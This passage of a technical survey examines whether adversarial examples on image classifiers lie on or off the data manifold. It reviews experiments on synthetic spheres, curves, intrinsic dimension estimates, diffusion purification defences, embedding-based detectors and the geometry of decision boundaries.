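If on-manifold adversarial examples are test errors, training on them should improve accuracy. Stutz and colleagues tested this by running the latent attack during training and training the network to predict the original labels. On FONTS, test error fell considerably, especially with few training images. With a learned manifold, accuracy still improved on FONTS, but the gain was smaller on EMNIST and weaker still on Fashion-MNIST. Accuracy on those two datasets improved more when they replaced the learned manifold with worst-case shifts, shears, scalings and rotations. Random transformations of the same kinds helped less.

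Accuracy fell slightly when one VAE-GAN was used for all classes, because the attack often turned an image into a member of another class but training kept the old label.

Ordinary robustness did not depend on accuracy in the same way, since the success rate of pixel attacks hardly changed as test error fell. This supports the fourth claim. For some networks, however, the attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time whatever the test error, because it could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The success rate had almost no room to rise if robustness got worse. Stutz and colleagues partly avoid this problem on CelebA, a set of face photographs, where the average perturbation size did not depend on test error either.

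The fourth claim is about what happens when a network gets more training data, so it is compatible with the loss of accuracy that adversarial training usually causes. On FONTS, adversarial training needed about 1.5 to 2 times as many images as ordinary training to reach the same accuracy.

### Why rare errors can be close to most points

Treating on-manifold adversarial examples as merely test errors because they have non-zero probability overlooks the difference between two quantities. Test error is the probability that a random image falls in the set of misclassified images. On-manifold vulnerability is the probability that a random image falls within an attacker's reach of that set. If test error is exactly zero, on-manifold vulnerability is practically zero too. If test error is above zero, the misclassified set can be so small that no test would ever include an image from it, and still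 be within reach of almost every image.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) produced such a case in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. Their two classes are concentric spheres with radii 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. They trained a ReLU network on 50 million random points and tested it on 10 million new points from each sphere, and it made no errors. Its error rate on the inner sphere was therefore below 3 in 10 million, with 95% confidence.

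They then ran PGD on the sphere, moving the point back to its original distance from the centre after every step, so it stayed on the manifold and its correct label could not change. On the inner sphere, the attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18. For comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

The shape of a high-dimensional sphere explains this. A point on the inner sphere has 500 coordinates whose squares add up to 1, so each coordinate is typically about 1/√500, or 0.045. Suppose a network errs on the cap of points whose first coordinate exceeds 0.23, about five times its typical size. Only one point in ten million lies in this cap. But nearly every other point has a first coordinate close to zero, so a step of about 0.23 in the right direction takes it into the cap. A random step of the same length would change the first coordinate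 by only about 0.01.

Gilmer and colleagues used a known geometric theorem to show that no other arrangement of the errors keeps them farther from the rest of the sphere on average. For a sphere of radius 1, the greatest possible distance from a typical point to the nearest error is:

| Share of the sphere misclassified | In 30 dimensions | In 500 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
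| 1 in 10,000 | 0.66 | 0.17 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.87 | 0.23 |

Two random points on the sphere are about 1.4 apart in either case.

Gilmer and colleagues also trained 60 networks of three designs on varying amounts of data. Wherever they could measure both a network's error rate and the average distance to an error, the distance was close to the theoretical maximum for that error rate. In this task, then, on-manifold robustness depends on test error, as Stutz and colleagues hold. But increasing the distance from 0.10 to 0.21 requires reducing the error rate from 1% to less than two in a million, and ordinary test sets are far too small to measure such rates.

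A simpler network shows how training can leave such errors behind. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500}\alpha_i z_i^2 = 1,$$

where the z_i are the coordinates of the input after a rotation. It classifies every point correctly only if all the α_i lie between 0.59 (1/1.3²) and 1. After training on a million points, 325 of the 500 were outside this range, yet the network made no errors on 20 million test points. A typical point spreads its length over all 500 axes, so values that are too high and too low cancel out. An error requires a point that leans unusually far towards the axes with wrong values. With 50 million training points, all 500 values were right and the adversarial examples disappeared.

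Ordinary training does not reliably find or keep an error-free solution. Gilmer and colleagues started one network with no errors and continued to train it. The average loss fell, but the worst-case loss rose, and after 1,000 steps the network had adversarial examples. The average could still fall because a few rare errors add almost nothing to it.

### How far the spheres resemble images

The spheres have 499 intrinsic dimensions and a codimension of 1, whereas estimates for CIFAR-10 put the intrinsic dimension between 9 and 32. The middle column of the table is therefore the better guide to photographs, and in that column rare errors do not have to be nearly as close to other points. They can still be close, since a tiny set of errors spread finely enough comes near every point in any number of dimensions.

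Real data also vary much more in some directions than in others. Gilmer and colleagues illustrated this on MNIST with two hypothetical sets of errors, each containing every point beyond a flat boundary.

| Set of errors | Share of digits in the set | Average distance to the set |
|---|---|---|
| Beyond a boundary across a high-variance direction | 1% | 6.6 |
| Beyond a boundary across a low-variance direction | 0.01% | 0.084 |
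| Errors of a trained convolutional network | 0.7% | 1.3 |

The second set is a hundred times rarer than the first but almost eighty times closer, so test error does not determine the distance to the nearest error in pixel space. The second set also illustrates Tanay and Griffin's tilting. The trained network's errors are much closer than its error rate requires, so a network could become more robust on MNIST without becoming more accurate.

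### Errors close to the true boundary

The two spheres have a gap between them, so no point is ambiguous. Kindermans and Staats object that both Gilmer's and Stutz's groups assumed separate manifolds for the classes, even though a handwritten 1 and 7 can be indistinguishable. Kindermans and Staats used a task in which one class can change gradually into the other: recognising curves that cross themselves. Confining the attack to the manifold removed more than 90% of the errors caused by a pixel attack of length 0.15.

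Kindermans and Staats also measured how difficult the misclassified images were. For each curve, they searched for the smallest change to its generating numbers that would flip the correct label. To avoid repeating the network's own mistakes, they guided the search with a second network trained on a different family of curves. Of the misclassified test curves, 53% were within 0.019 of the true boundary, compared with 6% of all test curves. The on-manifold adversarial examples were closer to the true boundary than typical curves, though not as close as the ordinary test errors. Many looked ambiguous to people. The errors from pixel attacks were no closer to the true boundary than average, and their crossings were often obvious.

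Here, the on-manifold adversarial examples resembled ordinary test errors in both difficulty and origin. This depended on the size of the training set. With about 33,000 curves instead of 66 million, accuracy on unaltered images was only 89%.

Some tasks with a known manifold have many on-manifold errors. *In-distribution adversarial attacks on object recognition models using gradient-free search* (2021) used computer-generated pictures of objects, with full control over the camera and lighting in the training images. Starting from correctly classified pictures, a search found an error in over 71% of cases by moving the camera, with an average change in position of 1.83%. Changing the lighting by an average of 6.52% produced an error in 42% of cases. A slight camera movement does not make one object look like another, so these errors are harder to excuse than errors involving a barely visible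 crossing.

### Training with noise

If pixel attacks succeed because they leave the manifold, training on images around the manifold should help. Kindermans and Staats added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 to every pixel during training. Accuracy under the pixel attack of length 0.15 rose from 12.9% to 92.8%, and the remaining errors were mostly on curves close to the true boundary.

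They describe the noise as inflating the manifold until it includes the attacked images, but the network was hardly ever trained on such images. Noise of this strength on 3,600 pixels almost always has a length close to 4.8, about thirty times that of the attack. An attacked image has a high likelihood under the noisy distribution, but the probability of drawing an image that close to a clean curve is practically zero. The same objection applies to the premise about non-zero probability.

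The distance to the decision boundary helps explain the effect. If a flat boundary is a distance d from an image, noise with standard deviation σ per pixel crosses it with probability 1 − Φ(d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At σ = 0.08, a network that classifies 99% of the noisy copies correctly needs d to be at least 2.33σ, or about 0.19, which is already farther than the attack can move the image.

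The defence becomes less effective at higher resolution. On 120 × 120 pixel images, an attack of length 0.30 reduced the noise-trained network's accuracy to 88.5%. This attack has the same strength per pixel as one of length 0.15 at the lower resolution. Kindermans and Staats note that similar training had worked less well on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and Sutton and colleagues found that noise left their CIFAR-10 networks about as vulnerable as before. The curve task's clean labels and nearly unlimited data probably explain part of the difference.

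### A result in the other direction

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, reached the opposite conclusion, that approximate on-manifold attacks succeed more often than off-manifold ones. The computer science bibliography dblp lists a journal version under the same title in *Pattern Recognition*, volume 159 (2025).

Their first attack, which resembles that of Stutz and colleagues, runs PGD on the compressed form of an image in a generative model. The table compares this attack with PGD on pixels, on networks trained in three ways.

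| Dataset and training | Accuracy, unaltered images | Under pixel attack | Under latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 98.8% | 3.9% | 10.7% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 98.7% | 95.5% | 15.5% |
| MNIST, on-manifold adversarial | 98.6% | 2.1% | 96.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 91.8% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 80.7% | 50.2% | 8.5% |
| CIFAR-10, on-manifold adversarial | 78.9% | 3.2% | 26.7% |
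| ImageNet, ordinary | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| ImageNet, adversarial | 73.3% | 38.9% | 7.2% |
| ImageNet, on-manifold adversarial | 78.1% | 0.03% | 27.5% |

Against ordinary networks, the latent attack was stronger only on CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100. Its clear advantage is against adversarially trained networks. Each kind of training protects mainly against its own kind of attack, although training on both together gave the MNIST network about 96% accuracy under either attack.

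Different size limits explain much of the latent attack's advantage. The pixel attack on CIFAR-10 could change each value by at most 8/255, the same limit used in adversarial training. The latent attack could change the compressed form by at most 0.1, but had no limit on pixel changes. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that its images are not close to the originals. A network that withstands small changes may fail on large ones whatever their direction, so the success rates do not show which directions are more dangerous.

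Another weakness is that the generative model may estimate the manifold poorly. On CIFAR-10, a small change to the compressed form made the images blurry, and Xiao and colleagues say that their generative model was not good enough. Blurry images are unlike the training photographs, so some of the network's errors on them are off-manifold errors. The changes in accuracy on unaltered images after on-manifold training are also consistent with a poor estimate. Accuracy rose by 3 points on ImageNet, where the generative model was better, but fell by 13 points on CIFAR-10 and 22 on CIFAR-100. Stutz and colleagues had also found that on-manifold training stops helping when the learned manifold is poor.

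Xiao and colleagues' second attack avoids the size problem by limiting every perturbation to a Euclidean length of 0.5. It also restricts perturbations to certain principal directions of the CIFAR-10 training images. An ordinary network's accuracy was 12% when the attack used the 500 directions of highest variance, 22% with the 500 of lowest variance, and 5% with all 3,072.

The meaning of this result depends on how the manifold is defined. A 500-dimensional flat space is much larger than the estimated data manifold, and most steps within it lead to images that no camera would produce. The experiment does show that the network is more sensitive to high-variance directions than to the very lowest-variance ones, which is evidence against an extreme tilt towards the latter. Shamir and colleagues found that on-manifold attacks had to be several times as long as unrestricted ones, but they confined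 the on-manifold attacks to far fewer directions, so the two results do not conflict.

For the adversarially trained network, Xiao and colleagues report accuracies of 58.74% and 66.43% with 1,000 directions. They attribute the lower figure to the low-variance directions, but their conclusion requires the reverse, so they probably swapped the labels.

Their theory does not show that on-manifold attacks are stronger either. It models each class as a normal distribution and measures loss by how improbable an image is under the fitted distribution. Any step off the manifold, in a direction where the data have no variance, has infinite loss, while a step along the manifold increases the loss by a finite amount. This explains why adversarial training, which searches for the worst loss within a small distance, would concentrate on off-manifold directions and neglect on-manifold ones.

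The four main experiments differ in all the respects that matter for the comparison:

| Experiment | Manifold | Limit on the on-manifold attack | How the correct label is preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stutz and colleagues | known for FONTS, otherwise learned | 0.3 per latent number | separate decoder for each class |
| Gilmer and colleagues | known | none; stops at the first error | points stay on their own sphere |
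| Kindermans and Staats | known | Euclidean length in latent space | program recomputes the label |
| Xiao and colleagues | learned, or high-variance directions | size in latent space, or pixel length 0.5 | class label given to the generative model, or small pixel changes |

The results are compatible where the manifold is known. On-manifold errors become rarer as a network approaches the correct rule, but when the manifold has many intrinsic dimensions, most points can still be close to an error even if the error rate is too small to measure. Xiao and colleagues' success rates do not refute this, because their comparison with pixel attacks also changes the size limit or the meaning of "on-manifold". Their finding that ordinary adversarial training gives little protection against large, realistic changes does not depend on having an exact manifold.

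### Newer attacks with diffusion models

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, produce more realistic pictures than the VAE-GANs of 2018. Attackers can steer these steps towards images that a classifier gets wrong. *NatADiff* (2025) steers them towards regions where two classes meet. The generated images contain more visual cues from the wrong class the closer they are to the classifier's decision boundary, and the paper suggests that this explains why the attack works. Such images resemble Kindermans and Staats's difficult curves more than a photograph with invisible noise. But as these cues increase, it becomes less certain that the original label is still correct, and no program can recompute the label of a photograph.

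*TRAIL* (2025) adjusts a diffusion model's weights during the attack because the model is designed to follow the distribution of natural images, while a good attack needs images with an unusually dense mixture of features that influence classifiers. The adjustment makes the model better at fooling classifiers but moves its output away from the natural distribution. A high success rate would therefore not show that natural images contain many on-manifold adversarial examples.

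## Whether attacks on real images leave the data manifold

For drawn curves and artificial shapes, a program can generate every image on the data manifold, so researchers can check whether a perturbation leaves it. We have no such program for photographs, so whether an attack on a photograph is off-manifold depends on how we define the manifold and how accurately we can locate it. Adversarial perturbations are so short that even a small error in locating the manifold can change the answer.

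### What counts as leaving the manifold

Any finite set of images lies on some long, winding curve, so the claim that photographs lie near a low-dimensional surface is meaningful only if it limits how much the surface can wind. Fefferman and colleagues require the surface to have volume at most V and reach at least τ, where reach is the largest distance within which every point has a single nearest point on the surface. Farther out, an image may be equally close to two parts of the surface, and "off the manifold" then has no clear direction.

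Their test asks whether any surface within these limits has a mean squared distance of about ε or less from the data. The number of images that guarantees a reliable answer does not depend on the ambient dimension, but it includes a term that grows like

$$\frac{V}{(\varepsilon\tau)^{k/2}},$$

where k is the intrinsic dimension. Suppose CIFAR-10 images, scaled to fit in a ball of radius 1, lay near a 20-dimensional surface with a volume of 1 and a reach of 0.1. Testing this to within the length of a typical attack, 0.3 before scaling, would give a term of about 10^49. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images. Fewer might be enough in practice, but the guarantee is of no use at this scale.

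Real photographs also form a layer of some thickness around any such surface. Rounding pixel values to 256 brightness levels moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.06, and camera noise with a standard deviation of one level moves it by about 0.22. An adversarial example can therefore be as close to the surface as an ordinary noisy photograph, but it differs in direction. Noise of length 0.22 spreads over 3,072 dimensions and moves the image only about 0.004 in any one of them, so an attack of the same length is 55 standard deviations of that noise out in its own direction. If the data form a thick cloud, an attack can leave it by being improbable, without being far away.

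A more basic objection is that distant parts of a photograph may vary independently. *Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation* (2024) points out that independent variables cannot lie on a low-dimensional manifold. Patches of 3 × 3 pixels lie near a two-dimensional surface. But if distant patches varied independently, their dimensions would add up, so a large photograph could have thousands of dimensions. The paper suggests modelling images as a Markov random field instead, in which nearby pixels depend on one another and distant ones can be independent.

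### How many dimensions image data have

Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated the dimension from the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours. As in the two-neighbour estimate, more similar distances imply a higher dimension. If T_j(x) is the distance from x to its j-th nearest neighbour, the estimate from N images and m neighbours is

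$$\hat{k} = \left[\frac{1}{N(m-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{m-1}\log\frac{T_m(x_i)}{T_j(x_i)}\right]^{-1}.$$

| Dataset | Estimate with 3 neighbours | With 20 neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7 | 13 |
| CelebA | 9 | 26 |
| CIFAR-10 | 13 | 26 |
| MS-COCO | 22 | 36 |
| ImageNet | 26 | 43 |

To check the method, Pope and colleagues generated pictures of one dog breed with a network that turns 128 numbers into an image, and let only ten of the numbers vary. With enough pictures, the estimates were around 10. The method assumes that images are evenly spread within each small neighbourhood, which may not be true of photographs. Pope and colleagues also note that nobody can be sure that a real dataset lies on or near a manifold.

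The estimated dimension also depends on the method. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux (2025), in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, tested eight estimators and examined how noise, curvature and sample size affect them. For MNIST, the three methods that Haldar and colleagues used gave values between 13 and 38, compared with 7 to 13 in the table. These differences change the ratio expected by chance. By the √(n/k) rule, an attack confined to k random directions in MNIST's 784-dimensional space needs to be about 11 times as long as an unrestricted attack if k is 7, but only 4.5 times as long if k is 38. A measured ratio of 7 would therefore be evidence of a special alignment if k is 38, but not if k is 7.

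Image data may also not have a single dimension. In *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) argue that image data form separate pieces, roughly one per class, with different dimensions. For example, the digit 8 can vary in more ways than a 1, and the shapes halfway between a 2 and an 8 are not digits. Their estimates of dimension varied widely between classes in five of six datasets.

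To test for gaps between the pieces, Brown and colleagues compared one generative network for a whole dataset with separate networks for each class, using the same amount of computation. A network that maps a connected set of codes continuously to images cannot produce disconnected pieces, so a single network must also generate images in any gaps. On a standard measure of the difference between generated and real images, where lower is better, separate networks reduced the score from 19.1 to 13.5 on MNIST and from 147 to 133 on CIFAR-10. Splitting the data at random made the score worse on both. The evidence is weaker on two other datasets. On photographs of house numbers, a random split did better than a split by class. On CIFAR-100, the split by class raised the score from 145 to 210, which Brown and colleagues attribute to having too few images per class.

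If images of cats and dogs lie on separate pieces of the data manifold, no path along it connects them, so any perturbation that really turns a cat into a dog must leave the manifold on the way. A latent-space attack that uses one generative model for all classes may then stop at an image that the model can generate but that lies in the gap between the pieces, and this image would be wrongly counted as on-manifold.

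### Locating the manifold

To tell whether a perturbation leaves the manifold, we need to know the manifold's position and directions near the image, not only its dimension. The table compares the main ways of estimating this position and these directions. For CIFAR-10, the errors in these estimates should be well below 0.3, the typical length of a successful attack on an ordinary network.

| Method | Assumption | Typical error on CIFAR-10 |
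|---|---|---|
| Principal components | Images lie near one flat space | about 3 with 216 directions |
| Autoencoder | A network can compress and reproduce every image | 0.55 or 7.9 |
| Diffusion model | Learned denoising steps lead back to realistic images | 2.8 to 3.6 |
| Nearest neighbours | Images are evenly spread between neighbours | gives a dimension, not a position |
| Known factors | A program's settings cover all variation | does not apply to photographs |

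The figure for principal components comes from the 5% of variance that 216 directions leave out. If pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, the total variance is 192, and 5% of it corresponds to a distance of about 3. Reducing the error to 0.3 would mean keeping 99.95% of the variance, including many directions that carry mostly fine texture and noise. The two autoencoder figures are the conflicting ones from Shamir and colleagues' experiments. The diffusion figures come from *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Yuezhang and Wei, 2025). They are distances between original images and attacked copies that a diffusion model had processed. These distances overstate the error if the model moves an image to a different but equally realistic one.

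Adding more images would reduce the error in estimating the manifold only slowly. Under one standard set of assumptions, the best possible method has a worst-case error that shrinks like N^(−2/(k+2)), ignoring logarithmic factors, where N is the number of images and k is the manifold's dimension. Fitting small flat pieces gives an error of roughly N^(−1/k). For a 20-dimensional manifold, halving the error would take about 2,000 times as many images with the best possible method and about a million times as many with flat pieces.

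Koulakis and Seibold compared these rates with measured errors on dSprites, where the manifold is known. The error from fitting flat pieces followed the slower rate more closely. At that rate, halving the error on a four-dimensional manifold takes 16 times as many images. The error of a variational autoencoder, a common kind of generative model, fell at a similar rate or more slowly. They could compute the manifold's directions and curvature almost exactly from neighbouring images on a dense grid because the factors that vary between images are known, but the grid becomes too large beyond four or five dimensions.

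### Perturbations that teach a new network nothing

Nakkiran designed his perturbations that fool only one network to isolate the off-manifold part of an attack, without having to estimate the manifold. He pictured the gradient of a network's loss as the sum of an on-manifold component, which contains features of the target class, and a random off-manifold component. An attack that turns a dog into an "aeroplane", for example, might make the picture bluer because aeroplanes usually appear against the sky. PGD follows both components. To remove the features, he trained ten more networks f_i on the same task and moved the image in the direction

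$$-\Bigl(\nabla_x L(f,x,y_{\text{target}}) + \mathbb{E}_i\bigl[\nabla_x L(f_i,x,y)\bigr]\Bigr).$$

This makes the attacked network f choose the target class while the other ten keep giving the correct label y.

The results were similar to those for Euclidean perturbations. With changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, the attack fooled f 98.6% of the time but fooled a newly trained network 0.8% of the time, whereas PGD fooled the new network 52.1% of the time. In the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, a network trained on these perturbations classified 2.5% of clean test images correctly, compared with 23.7% for one trained on PGD perturbations.

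A network can therefore be vulnerable in directions that carry no useful information about the classes. This doesn't establish whether those directions leave the data manifold, because the method selects perturbations that don't fool other networks. Frozen random weights would produce off-manifold perturbations of this kind, since every network starts with different weights. But networks also make different errors on ordinary images, so some of the perturbations could lie on the manifold. If all networks tilt their boundaries along the same low-variance directions, some off-manifold perturbations will fool all of them, and this method would exclude those.

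The second term in the formula removes features of the target class, but it also makes the ten networks more confident in the original class, so it may add faint features of that class to the image. A new network would then learn to connect those features with the wrong label, which could make it less accurate on clean images than if the perturbations were uninformative. In a footnote, Nakkiran describes a variant that instead subtracts the other networks' gradients towards the target class. This would avoid most of the problem, and he reports that it works well for small perturbations.

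Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They added that the result fits their finding that a new network can learn more from perturbations that transfer better between networks.

### Projecting images back onto the manifold

If attacks work by leaving the manifold, moving each image back onto it before classification should defeat them. Diffusion purification, the best-known attempt, adds enough random noise to the image to mask a small perturbation, then removes the noise step by step with a diffusion model trained on natural images. An older method uses an energy-based model, which learns to give realistic images low scores, and adjusts the image in many small, noisy steps towards lower scores.

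DiffPure, a diffusion defence, had an initially reported robust accuracy of 70.6% on CIFAR-10 against changes of up to 8/255. Its evaluation used approximate gradients because computing exact gradients through every purification step took too much memory. Du, Hill and Cai (2026) solved this in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* by storing only the intermediate images and recomputing the rest. They attacked with exact gradients averaged over 20 random runs and judged each attacked image over 50 purifications.

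| Purifier | Dataset and limit | Earlier figure | Exact gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, continuous steps | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 70.6% | 42.8% |
| Diffusion, discrete steps | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.7% | 35.3% |
| Energy-based model | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.9% | 6.1% |
| Diffusion, with ResNet-50 | ImageNet, 4/255 | 40.9% | 22% |
| Diffusion, with WideResNet-50-2 | ImageNet, 4/255 | 44.4% | 34% |

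The ImageNet figures come from only 100 images, so they could be off by eight or nine percentage points. For comparison, the best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in Salvatore and colleagues' study reached 71% at the same limit of 8/255.

A weak attack can make a defence look more robust than it is. One common shortcut runs the purifier normally but computes the gradient as if the purifier left the image unchanged, and the continuous diffusion defence kept 86% accuracy against it. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that the shortcut works for blurring or image compression, which change an image little, but not for diffusion models, which change even clean images considerably. Recent evaluations, such as the one in *AMRM-Pure* (2026), therefore use exact gradients with 200 attack steps and 20 random runs per step.

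Randomness protects the defence even against exact gradients. Yuezhang and Wei found that the purifier's noise caused about 170 times as much variance in its output as changes to the input did. Perturbations computed for two different noise draws had a correlation of 0.08, so an attacker who does not know the draw is optimising against a different function from the one that will classify the image. When the attack and the test used the same draw, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 71.9% to 23.7%. A real attacker would not know the draw, so 23.7% understates the defence's security, but it is the better measure of how purification affects the geometry.

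Yuezhang and Wei also tested whether purification brings an attacked image back to the original, and found that it moves the image further away. Attacked CIFAR-10 images started about 1.1 from the originals and ended 2.8 to 3.6 away, depending on the kind of diffusion process. The purified images could still have returned to the manifold, since a purifier could turn a photograph of a cat into one of a slightly different, equally realistic cat. By a statistical measure of similarity, the purified images were closer to clean ones as a group, but this measure did not reliably predict which purifiers were more robust.

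Compression predicted robustness much better. With the noise draw held fixed, a purifier maps a small ball of images around the original to a smaller ball, from a radius of 1.0 to 0.24 in one case. Running the same process for longer shrank small random perturbations more and raised accuracy:

| Purification steps | Remaining length of a small perturbation | Robust accuracy, fixed noise |
|---|---|---|
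| 10 | 55% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 30% | 8.6% |
| 100 | 23% | 23.7% |
| 150 | 20% | 35.3% |

According to their theoretical analysis, the compression acts mainly off the manifold and largely preserves on-manifold changes. This is consistent with projection, but it does not show that the original attack had any special relation to the manifold. A perfect projection onto 26 random dimensions out of 3,072 would also shrink a typical perturbation to 9% of its length. By the √(n/k) rule, an attacker would then need perturbations about 11 times as long, even if the decision boundary were unrelated to the manifold. The compression's success is therefore expected under both the off-manifold hypothesis and chance.

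A purifier's failure is no easier to interpret. A perfect projection would leave an attacker only on-manifold perturbations, which had to be 1.87 long on average to fool the classifier in Shamir and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments. A limit of 8/255 per pixel value allows a length of at most 1.74, so the classifier should probably still get more than half of the images right. With diffusion defences, it gets fewer than that right. The estimate of 1.87 may be too high, because it depends on a rough approximation of the manifold and a different classifier. Alternatively, the purifier is itself a neural network and may have its own adversarial examples, which it moves to realistic images of the wrong class. The attack would then exploit an error in the projection and reveal little about the classifier's boundary. Testing a purifier on images with known factors would distinguish these explanations,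 because researchers could compare its output with the exact projection.

### Leaving the manifold of embeddings

Some detectors look for departures from a manifold inside the network instead of in pixel space. Vision-language models such as CLIP turn each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that the model can compare with the embedding of a text. *GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the embeddings of clean and attacked images. Clean embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others. For one version of CLIP, the embeddings of attacked images had more of their length in the directions along which clean embeddings hardly vary, and the ten main directions of clean embeddings reproduced them less accurately. The two groups also differed strongly along the main directions, so the shift was only partly off-manifold.

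Their detector flags images whose embeddings are unusually far from a batch of clean ones. They measured its performance by the chance that a random attacked image scores as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing would give 50%. With CLIP on ImageNet, scoring images by their average distance to the ten nearest clean embeddings gave 99.7%. With ALBEF, a model that merges images and text, the same measure gave 52% for attacks on the merged embedding. A measure that accounts for the different variances gave 81%.

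These results concern the manifold of embeddings. If an image's embedding is truly outside the set of embeddings of realistic photographs, the image must be off the data manifold. But we can't tell from this at what angle the perturbation left the image manifold, because the model could magnify a tiny off-manifold component into a large shift in the embedding. The attacks were also designed to move the embedding away from its original position, which makes a large shift less surprising.

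An image can also leave the data manifold without its embedding looking unusual. When Hasanebrahimi and colleagues let the attacker take the detector into account, the detection performance of the nearest-neighbour score for CLIP fell from nearly 100% to between 60% and 74% on two sets of captioned photographs. A score based on local intrinsic dimension did better in most cases, but for one version of CLIP its performance fell from 99% to 32%, which means attacked images usually looked less suspicious than clean ones.

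## How near the boundary is, in how many directions, and how curved

A network gives scores for any input, so we can measure its decision boundary directly, whereas we have to estimate the data manifold of photographs. But the input space has too many directions to search them all. A successful attack therefore gives only an upper bound on the distance to the boundary, because it may have missed a shorter perturbation. Certification methods give a lower bound by proving that no perturbation below a certain length changes the label.

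### Fifty perpendicular directions

A single shortest perturbation shows how near the boundary is, but not how much of it is near. Paiton and colleagues therefore searched for many perturbations of each image, each perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The search for the m-th perturbation δ_m minimises

$$\frac{1}{L(x+\delta_m)} + \kappa\,\lVert\delta_m\rVert,$$

where L is the loss for the correct class, so the first term shrinks as the network's answer gets worse, and the second penalises length. A search over κ sets the balance between them. The perturbed image must be misclassified, its pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, and δ_m must be perpendicular to δ_1, …, δ_{m−1}. The first perturbation approximates the shortest one overall, the second approximates the shortest one perpendicular to the first, and so on.

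They did this for 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, that both an ordinary and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 classified correctly. They stopped at 50 directions per image to limit computation, and the search found all 50 for every image.

The distance to the boundary grew slowly from one direction to the next, with most of the growth in the first few. The table gives the accuracy that remains when an attacker may use only the first, second or tenth direction.

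| Perturbation length | Ordinary: 1st | 2nd | 10th | Adversarially trained: 1st | 2nd | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% | 95% | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| 0.1 | 51% | 63% | 84% | 86% | 91% | 91% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 4.8% | 10% | 80% | 89% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 65% | 84% | 87% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 36% | 55% | 74% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.7% | 5.5% | 17% |

These figures are based on the 100 images. Each is the network's accuracy on unaltered images multiplied by the share of the 100 that the perturbation had not yet pushed across the boundary, so 1.9% corresponds to two images.

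For the ordinary network, a perturbation of length 0.25 in the tenth direction still fools the network on 89 of the 100 images. If the boundary were flat and 0.1 away, a random direction would typically need a length of about 5.5. Adversarial training moves the boundary away in all ten directions. (The paper's abstract speaks of distances that "reduce" after adversarial training, but the results show the reverse.)

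The larger WideResNet-70-16 gave similar results. Its distances to the boundary hardly differed from those of the ResNet-50 with ordinary training, and were somewhat larger with adversarial training, as its higher robust accuracy would suggest. The distances differed much more between training methods than between the two networks.

The MNIST results differed more from the CIFAR-10 results than the paper's phrase "largely consistent" suggests. A perturbation of length 2 in the first direction fooled the ordinary network on 98% of the digits, but in the fifth direction it did so on only 15%. For more than 95% of the digits, the search found fewer than 30 directions. Paiton and colleagues attribute this to the limits on pixel values. Most pixels in a digit are fully black or fully white and can change in only one direction, which blocks many perturbations. The evidence that the boundary stays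 close in dozens of directions is therefore strongest for CIFAR-10, and nobody has repeated the measurement on photographs of ordinary size.

### What a flat boundary would allow

A flat boundary could not produce the CIFAR-10 figures by itself. An image at distance d from such a boundary, in the direction of the unit vector w, reaches it after moving d_i = d / (w · u_i) along another unit vector u_i. If the u_i are perpendicular to one another, the squares of w · u_i add up to at most 1, so

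$$\sum_i \frac{1}{d_i^2} \;\le\; \frac{1}{d^2}.$$

If the first perturbation is the shortest possible, then d₁ = d, and all the other directions run parallel to the boundary and never reach it. If instead k directions all reach the boundary within a length ε, the boundary is at most ε/√k away.

For 54 of the 100 images, the first perturbation had to be longer than 0.1, and for 89 the boundary was within 0.25 along the tenth direction, so at least 43 images are in both groups. If the boundary near these images were a single flat surface, it would be at most 0.25/√10, or 0.079, away, and the first search would have returned a perturbation more than a quarter longer than necessary.

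The boundary may curve around the image, or several wrong classes may lie close to the image on different sides. Both explanations are more likely than an error of that size, though such an error is possible. With two flat boundaries and five directions leading to each, the nearest boundary could be 0.11 away, which removes the contradiction.

Paiton and colleagues found several wrong classes near most images. They measured this variety by entropy, which is higher when more classes occur and when they occur more evenly. For the ordinary ResNet-50, the entropy ranged from 1.0 for cars to 1.8 for trucks. This is equivalent to between two and six equally common wrong classes, depending on the image's class and the base of the logarithm. Adversarial training raised the entropy for all classes except birds and ships. They took this as a sign that the nearest wrong classes have less to do with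 similarity of meaning after such training. In the WideResNet, the entropy rose for only six of the ten classes.

### Between the directions

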